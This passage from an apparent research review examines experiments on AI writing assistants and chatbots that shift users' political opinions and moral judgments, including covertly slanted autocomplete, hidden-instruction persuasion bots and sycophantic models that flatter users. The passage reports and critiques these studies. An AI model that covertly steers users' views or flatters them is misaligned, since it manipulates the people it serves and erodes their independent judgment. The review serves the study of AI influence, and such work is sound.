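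Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers reported about themselves on the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the best evidence that the changes were mostly distortions rather than corrections, but it isn't conclusive, because writers and readers may use a scale differently. For example, if readers rate a writer as 80% confident when the writer would say 70%, text that conveys more confidence will look less accurate even when it isn't.

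The writers could still be right that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better. An opinion has both reasons and a strength, and a model can state a writer's reasons more clearly than the writer did while making the writer sound more certain than they are. Writers can easily check the reasons, but it is hard for them to judge how strong the opinion sounds to a stranger, who has only the words, because they already know how strongly they feel and may read that into the text.

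A writer's approval is therefore a good reason to let them send the text, but it doesn't make the text a reliable measure of their opinion. A council might learn more about why residents oppose a bus lane from AI-assisted letters than from unaided ones, but the assisted letters could mislead it about how strongly residents oppose the lane, even if all of them had read and approved their own letters. The writers also rated their agreement before they saw the AI paragraph, and a few may have come to hold the stronger view it expressed by the time they chose it.

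## Opinions as people hold them

The opinion a resident holds about the bus lane may differ from the one in her AI-assisted letter. To find out what she thinks, a researcher has to ask her when she has no AI at hand, or watch what she does.

Studies usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, have a random half of them use an AI, and then ask everyone to rate the statement again without it. But people may give the answer they think the researchers want, or repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and an opinion reported two minutes after a conversation may not last. Researchers therefore hide the key question among unrelated ones, collect the first rating weeks early, or repeat the survey months later. Some also measure behavior, such as donations of real money. Faking an opinion then costs people money, though how much they give also depends on things other than their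 opinion.

### Why persuasion is not convergence

Most of this research measures persuasion, which is how far opinions move toward the position the AI argues for. That can make people more alike, but it doesn't have to. Write x for a person's opinion and m for the model's position, and suppose everyone moves a fraction k of the way toward the model:

x′ = x + k(m − x) = (1 − k)x + km

The term km is the same for everybody, so it moves the average without affecting the differences between people. Those differences and the standard deviation all shrink to (1 − k) of their old size. If everyone instead moves by the same number of points, the average changes but the differences and the standard deviation stay the same.

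The six residents who rated the bus lane 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 show how much this matters. The table gives three ways in which chatbots might persuade them:

| | Average | Standard deviation | Gap between drivers and bus riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3.11 | 6 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 10 | 6 | 2.49 | 4.8 |
| Everyone moves up one point | 6 | 3.11 | 6 |
| Drivers move a fifth of the way to 0, bus riders a fifth of the way to 10 | 5 | 3.46 | 6.8 |

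A study that reported only the average would find one point of persuasion in each of the second and third rows, although the residents converge in only one of them. It would find no persuasion in the last row, where the chatbot agrees with whoever is talking to it and the two camps move apart.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first experiment on whether a writing assistant can change its users' opinions on a public issue. They had 1,506 Americans reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about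 a quarter of these people took no suggestions. Even so, each version of the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued for the position it was instructed to support.

In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had written with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 the other way. Each assistant moved the opinions expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as it moved the opinions people reported in the survey.

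The assistants in the experiment shifted users' opinions, but there is little sign that they made those opinions more alike. If the survey answers are coded as −1, 0 and 1, the published figures imply a variance of about 0.68 among people who wrote alone and 0.66 among those who used the favorable assistant. The two assistants also moved their users' opinions about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Slanted assistants would make a population's opinions more alike only if most of the assistants leaned the same way.

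Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task because they worried that people would feel committed to their answers. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, but the assistants had influenced even those recollections, so it is impossible to tell whose opinions changed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others dealt with this problem in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and suggestions in favor of the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the other, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions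 of those with a slanted assistant shifted toward its position, while the opinions of those without one did not shift.

People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted their views less than people who saw them as suggestions, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. Accepting the suggestions doesn't fully explain it either, because the roughly 30% who accepted none also shifted. Warning people about the slant made no difference. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

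Nobody checked whether these changes lasted. One possible mechanism Williams-Ceci lists is that people adjust their reported attitude to fit what they have just written, and an opinion held for that reason might not last a week. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistant, so the results show how a biased assistant can affect opinions but don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are.

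### A long argument and eight weeks of asides

AI persuades people most when they discuss an issue with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters had been paid to research the issues and could win up to £1,000.

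The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

These results suggest some convergence on the position argued for. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. The AI also outperformed human persuaders by more among people who started with low agreement (8.7 points) than among those who started with high agreement (3.7 points). This fits the formula in which people further from the model's position move more, although people near the top of a scale also have less room to move up.

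Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Effects on behavior also faded. People who could give away any part of a £1 bonus gave Save the Children 21 pence more after talking to an AI than after a neutral chat, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

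But people rarely ask a chatbot for a 14-minute political argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot persuades people without one. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

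The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The interval for the covert argument's effect on support runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their opinions shifted no further. A passing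 remark in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than an argument. People with the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues' chatbots argued against each person's own view, so the experiment also provides evidence about the spread of opinions. The open conversation moved initial supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations toward opposition and initial opponents 0.22 toward support, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by roughly 0.64. The covert chatbot narrowed it by about 0.08. However, it is unusual for a persuader to argue against whatever view each person holds. A company that wanted to promote basic income would argue for it with everybody, which would do less to bring supporters and opponents together.

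Together, the two studies imply that the amount of political conversation matters as much as the model's skill. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% on elections or voting. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 9% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for political information in the four weeks before the 2024 election, compared with 54% who had relied on television. The chatbot share has probably grown since.

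### Studies that measured spread itself

A chatbot that discusses policy with no instructions to persuade is closer to what most people use. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six leading models, three quarters of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. The researchers chose proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. Organizers of such polls survey a representative group of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts.

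On a scale from 0 to 10, people's ratings changed by about one point on average after they discussed the issue with a model, and the average shifts across proposals tended to resemble those in the polls. But the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the chats, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the chats but shrank by 0.31 in the polls. The rise in standard deviation was not clearly different from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so these results are better evidence that the chatbots failed to make opinions more alike than that they made them more varied.

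It may seem odd that six models with such similar effects left people no more alike. But people react differently to the same conversation, and those differences add spread. If the reactions are unrelated to where people started, then

new variance = (1 − k)² × old variance + variance of the reactions

If opinions have a standard deviation of 3, each person is pulled toward the model with strength k = 0.05, and reactions vary with a standard deviation of 1.3, the new standard deviation is 3.13. The spread rises even though the pull is the same for everyone. Opinions converge only if the pull is strong enough to outweigh the scatter it causes.

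One study did find a loss of spread, though in people's value priorities rather than their opinions on issues. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how far each participant's value profile was from their group's average. Soon after a conversation with an LLM, these distances had not clearly changed. By the study's third phase, they had fallen by 7.6–22.4% in the three LLM groups and risen by 11.5% in the comparison group. Some of the difference between the groups therefore comes from the comparison group's rise, which is unexplained. The paper also describes the profiles as less varied in magnitude but not more similar, which presumably means that people's priorities became less pronounced but not more alike.

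### Models that agree with their users

Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. As *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out, a user who asks whether movies are getting longer will probably hear support for the idea, and so will a user who asks whether movies are getting shorter. If this strengthens both hunches, a model that everyone uses could push people's opinions further apart, as in the last row of the table.

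Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that chatbots instructed to validate people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented only one side's facts. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants reported their views on a polarizing topic such as gun control, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate them, or one instructed to disagree. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who review the study in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes.

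Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence that everyday sycophancy does not push people's views further apart. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not.

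The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. When instructed to be even more agreeable, the AI narrowed the gap less, but the gap was still no wider than among people who had no chat (p = 0.34).

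This seems to happen because a biased adviser can still be informative. An AI that gives 63% more arguments for a person's side still gives about five opposing arguments for every eight supporting ones, and the person may not have thought of those five. The gap narrowed more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others did, which suggests that they discount the flattery.

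The result may not carry over to heated political issues. Someone choosing how to invest may never have heard the case for the other option, but most people with a firm view on gun control have heard the other side many times. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measures the gap between two groups, so it also doesn't establish that the members of each group became more alike.

Other studies mostly find that political conversations with AI moderate people's views or leave them unchanged. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI told to weaken people's views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, while an AI told to strengthen views had no detectable effect. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarized opinions of 1,035 people, whose opinions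 then became less polarized. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes a *Financial Times* analysis that used other software to simulate hardline partisans, and the chatbots steered those on both sides away from extreme beliefs.

Some people seem to react the other way. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), based on 336 people, found that chatbots seemed to persuade people with moderate views, while those with extreme views sometimes held to them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. If this is common, people with moderate views would become more alike, while people with extreme views would not move. The finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is more a hypothesis than a measurement.

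Sycophancy is a response to what the user has just typed, but a model that remembers a user for months could adapt much further. If it fully adopted each user's position, m would equal x in the formula, and nobody would move. Whether personalization preserves differences of opinion in practice is mostly untested. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) works out mathematically when personalized models can preserve variety between writers, but it covers language, not opinions. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people seek advice from personalized or ordinary models for five days and found differences in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is a short time for testing effects on opinion, and the reported differences don't concern political opinions.

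### When models also learn from their users

The experiments treat the model as fixed, but developers train new versions partly on what users write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this creates a feedback loop that could lock a population into a false belief.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making imperfect measurements, which would eventually lead to the right answer. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result. Users take this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates, so they count their evidence twice, become too certain and pass that certainty back to the AI. Write λ₁ for the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ for the weight each user gives the AI's. The group gets stuck on a wrong answer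 if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Lock-in would look certain for a model with a billion users only if the AI gave each user the same weight however many there were. If it averages over its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means that users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual falls as a group grows. People defer to AI only some of the time. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants who judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy changed their answer in about a third of the cases where an AI disagreed. The mathematical model also assumes a question with a right answer, which many political questions don't have.

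To look for the loop in real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on a third-party site over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their diversity score is

D = 1 − log(average of T/Tᵤᵥ) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and Tᵤᵥ is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. With 10,000 concepts in the tree, D would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 100. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

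The main analysis used concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in the diversity of these concepts turned downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

The method assumes that anything else affecting diversity changes smoothly, so a sudden bend must come from the new version. But a new version can also change who uses a site and what for. If it is better at one kind of task, people with that task may join while others leave, making the messages less varied without anyone changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1% of users. Diversity within each user's messages fell after the updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on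 the main one (p = 0.07). Even the same user may also bring different tasks to a better model. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

The score also measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A user who asks for help defending abortion rights and one who asks for help opposing them both raise the concept of abortion. Their messages could become more similar on this measure while their opinions moved further apart.

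A more direct test would be to ask users and non-users the same political questions for several years and compare how the spread of opinions changes in each group. No such study seems to exist yet. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year about their awareness, use and perceptions of LLMs. Researchers could add the political questions to a panel like this one. They would still have to account for users being younger than non-users. Users may also pass on to their friends what they got from a chatbot, which would make the two groups look alike even if AI had influenced both.

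## Moral expression and moral judgment

Suppose a driver stops in the bus lane to let his elderly mother out near a clinic. A resident who sees him may call him selfish (moral vocabulary), decide that he did wrong (verdict), explain that rules must apply to everyone (principle), and refuse to stop there when driving her own father (conduct). AI could change any of these without changing the others. For example, a chatbot that polishes her written complaint may replace "selfish" with "inconsiderate" while her verdict stays the same.

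### How researchers measure morality

Most counts of moral words rely on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. The theory groups moral concerns into five foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, also called sanctity. Some versions add liberty. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for each of the five, and a text's score is the share of its words that appear on a list.

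Word lists miss accusations that use no moral words, such as "He left his mother standing in the rain." They also count words used in non-moral senses, such as "fair" in "The fair opens on Saturday." *MFTCXplain* (2025) adds that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday conversation, and cites research showing that people's use of a foundation's words does not consistently reflect how much they care about that foundation. Programs trained on labeled examples can use context. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that such programs still detect moral content better than general LLMs that are only prompted to find it.

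To measure verdicts, researchers describe an act and ask how wrong it is, often on a scale from 1 to 9. To learn about principles, they can ask for reasons or look for a pattern in verdicts on dilemmas where breaking a rule would lead to a better outcome. Utilitarians judge an act by its outcomes, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

A single dilemma can't separate the two. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care deeply about the rule against killing or may just be indifferent to the five. The process dissociation method therefore uses pairs of dilemmas. In one version the harm brings a large benefit, and in the other it does not. Then:

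outcome score U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

rule score R = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects 9 of 10 harms with small benefits and 6 of 10 with large ones. Her outcome score is 0.3 and her rule score is 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. Another person rejects 6 of 10 in both cases, so his scores are 0 and 0.6. Both rejected the same number of harms with large benefits, but only her answers depended on the size of the benefits.

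### Moral values in rewritten posts

Sourati and colleagues tested whether LLM rewriting hides a writer's moral values, as it hides other traits. They used 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had completed a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. Classifiers used the posts to predict whether each person scored high or low on a foundation. Their average F1 score was 0.640 on the original posts and 0.578 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.521 for guessing. Rewriting removed about 52% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, a larger loss than for any other trait in the study except age.

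The errors were also systematic, with the classifiers more often labeling people as having strong moral concerns after rewriting (d = 0.61). A reader who trusted these labels would overestimate how much people care about morality and miss some of the differences between them.

Some individual cues remained after rewriting. The correlation between concern for purity and the use of religious words was 0.206 before and 0.211 after, though the link between purity and words about sanctity was no longer statistically significant. The reported loss of the link between loyalty and words about friends is doubtful. That correlation fell only from 0.075 to 0.060, which would still be clearly significant in a sample of more than 3,600 texts. Its published interval is also identical to the one for an unrelated result on extraversion, so the interval may be a copying error.

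Researchers requested these rewrites. No study seems to have measured directly whether moral language in public text has become more alike since 2022. Such a study would have to compare how much writers differ in their use of each foundation's words, and text length would again distort the comparison. If 1% of a writer's words are moral, chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point in 100-word posts and about half a point in 400-word posts. If posts became longer, writers would therefore appear to converge morally even if their concerns had not changed. A court ruling or a war that had everyone discussing the same issue would also create this appearance.

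### Which moral concerns models favor

If ordinary use does pull people's moral expression in one direction, the models' own moral leanings are the best clue to which direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short descriptions of moral violations that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority, loyalty and sanctity. The exact weights varied by company, but each company's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a research review that similarly concluded that models favor individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community.

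A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict its advice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' verdicts on concrete cases can differ from the abstract principles they endorse. It also cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its justifications to the user's apparent identity. Such a model might give a conservative user arguments from loyalty and a liberal user arguments from care, which would tend to preserve the difference between them.

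*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses cases closer to real advice. They are 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, for example for refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dilemmas came with 51,776 human verdicts and reasons, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers had ten models judge the same cases equally often, then sorted the values in all the reasons into 60 categories.

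The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned. For people, the top ten made up only 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same, so models did not favor unusual values. They relied much more heavily on a few common ones:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
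| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The gap within a single dilemma was smaller. On a scale where 0 means that every reason cites the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Part of each gap may come from the software that extracted the values, since it had to interpret casual Reddit comments from people and tidy prose from models. Giving models a sample of the values that people cite on a topic increased the variety of values by 13.1%.

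Verdicts showed a similar pattern. Models matched people well where nearly everyone agreed, but where people were evenly divided, the share of GPT models' verdicts approving of the act differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points. If half of people approved, for example, a typical GPT model would approve about 16% or 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues note that these divisive cases are probably where people most want advice.

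### Chatbots instructed to change moral judgments

Two experiments from April 2026 tested whether a conversation can change a person's moral judgment. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating an act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something else, such as cats and dogs.

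These are the average ratings for the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The immediate effects were large by the paper's measure (d = 1.58 for strictness and 0.74 for leniency). The abstract describes them as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people rate the same acts again. In the neutral condition, acts that people had first rated above 5 got lower ratings at the two-week follow-up (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued for leniency. So some of the lasting change toward leniency would probably have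 happened anyway.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the chat (p = 0.026), but this overall effect was gone two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues analyzed each direction separately, they found no significant change after arguments for leniency. After arguments for strictness, they found an increase only at the follow-up. The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent, though not clearly zero. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only how immoral the act was, which may explain the difference.

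By design, this chatbot pushed every rating toward the middle of the scale, which is a kind of convergence. The gap between acts that people judged harshly and acts they judged mildly fell from 4.3 points to 2.3. But people responded very differently to the arguments for strictness, and the standard deviation of the ratings targeted by those arguments rose from 0.90 to 2.02. Part of that rise was inevitable because these ratings were initially confined to the bottom of the scale.

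In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GPT-4o opposing moral theories. One argued from rules and the other from outcomes. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. The table gives their average scores from the process dissociation method, in standardized units, with standard deviations in brackets:

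| Leaning | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward rules | Rule-based | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Toward rules | Outcome-based | −0.25 (0.77) | −0.30 (1.14) | −0.15 (1.05) |
| Toward outcomes | Rule-based | −0.18 (0.75) | −0.34 (0.97) | −0.33 (1.04) |
| Toward outcomes | Outcome-based | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning toward rules and 0.98 in their leaning toward outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting differences as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their answers.

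The second study, with 274 Americans, included a group without AI, which the first study lacked. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, those who used the rule-based chatbot leaned more toward rules (d = 0.77) and less toward outcomes (d = −0.75), while those who used the outcome-based chatbot leaned more toward outcomes (d = 0.67). The researchers did not follow up with participants later. Participants also rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the death penalty. A statistical model linked the stronger leaning toward rules to lower support for ten of them, by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The stronger leaning toward outcomes had no clear link to support for any policy. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the leanings, so the evidence that the leanings changed people's views on policy is weaker than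 the evidence that the chatbots changed the leanings.

People did not become more alike in the first study. Among users of the rule-based chatbot, the leaning toward rules shifted, but its standard deviation barely changed, from 0.87 before to 0.84 right after. Spread rose on the three other measures. The two chatbots pushed users in opposite directions, so the standard deviation of the leaning toward rules across all 124 people rose from about 0.82 to 1.10.

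In both experiments, researchers told the chatbots to shift people's moral judgments, with different people or different judgments pushed in opposite directions. The results establish that a conversation can shift moral judgments for at least two weeks. They don't show that ordinary use makes those judgments more alike, because an ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and may not push consistently in any direction.

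### Advice that nobody told the model to slant

The closest evidence on ordinary advice comes from early versions of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes advised for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed each participant one of these answers, then asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

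Among people who read advice in favor of pushing him, 70% approved of doing so, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it. When the researchers deleted ChatGPT's reasons and left only its recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the reasons made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. These figures may overstate how much people in general would follow such advice, because the analysis included only the 1,269 people who later remembered correctly who had advised them and what the advice was.

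The study has no group without advice, so it can't show whether advice reduced disagreement. If a share p of people approve of pushing, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 2p(1 − p). That is 42% among people advised to push and 39% among those advised not to. If half would have approved without advice, the chance of disagreement would have been 50%, and consistent advice in either direction would have made people more alike. But if only 30% would have approved, advice to push would have turned a minority into a majority and left the chance of disagreement at 42%. Since ChatGPT gave both answers, its users as a group would have stayed almost evenly divided. Krügel and colleagues note that later versions recognized the dilemma and no longer took a side.

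Other studies confirm that people follow moral advice from AI, but in these studies, as in the April experiments, the researchers mostly chose what the model would advise. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after a stranger offers $300. GPT-4o had written arguments for keeping the promise and for taking the money. In a study of 490 people, participants changed their ratings by an average of 18.5 points out of 100 after reading one side. That average ignores the direction of change, so it includes any random variation between the two ratings. People followed the advice just as much when the same chatbot had earlier answered a question about lazy teammates by recommending interpretive dance. In a further study, obviously absurd reasons seemed to make the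 advice less persuasive.

The advice does not always influence people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did, but not decisions based on negative emotions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a recorded robotic voice gave answers that most people would reject. Unlike in the trolley experiment, people went along with it more when it gave reasons (d = 0.80). Perhaps people who are torn will follow a recommendation without reasons, but need reasons to accept an answer that seems wrong.

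Advice can even increase disagreement by changing minds on both sides. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), over 30% of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley-type dilemma after an LLM argued against it. If 80% of a population approved of an act and 30% of each side switched, approval would fall to 62%, and the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree would rise from 32% to 47%.

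None of these experiments reports whether people's verdicts became less varied after they consulted an ordinary model that was not told what to advise. A suitable test would give the same everyday dilemmas to people with and without a current chatbot and compare the spread of their verdicts and reasons. The results on Reddit dilemmas suggest that reasons would converge more than verdicts, since models cite a narrow set of values even when their verdicts differ.

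### Moral conduct

Real dilemmas usually involve the user, so sycophancy can affect a model's verdict. If two flatmates each ask a chatbot about the same quarrel, it may tell both of them that they are right. To limit sycophancy, Russo and colleagues rewrote the Reddit posts before testing models on them.

Such advice could make their conduct more alike even if it drives their verdicts apart. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with an affirming chatbot were less willing to repair it than those who used a less flattering one. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If both flatmates become less willing to apologize, they end up behaving the same way while disagreeing more than before. However, the study measured only stated willingness, so it did not establish how many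 people would actually have apologized.

People also seem to like this kind of advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most users given a choice picked the affirming chatbot over more balanced ones, because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood. By the end of the study, they were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. If people ask chatbots for advice instead of friends and family, they may hear fewer objections from people who know both sides of a quarrel.

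Few studies measure moral conduct directly. The best measurements come from the donation experiments on persuasion, but those tested whether people gave more, not whether the amounts they gave became more alike.

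## What these signals can show about values

An opinion alone doesn't show which value is behind it or whether it rests on a factual mistake. A resident who opposes a bus lane may value her independence, worry about a neighbor who needs the parking spaces, or wrongly believe that the lane slows ambulances.

### What values are

Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists distinguish a thing's value, a quality it has or that people attribute to it, from a person's values, which are broad goals and guiding principles. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. An attitude, by contrast, usually concerns a particular action, object or situation. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and self-direction. Nearly everyone cares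 about several of them, so people differ mainly in which they put first when two conflict.

One value affects many opinions. In the 2002–2003 European Social Survey, more than 35,000 respondents rated how much they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Those who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and those who prioritized universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tended to agree more. These are only tendencies, so an opinion is an uncertain guide to the values behind it.

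Preferences differ from values too. In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, even though he doesn't value his opponent's injury.

A simple model shows how values and factual beliefs combine in an opinion:

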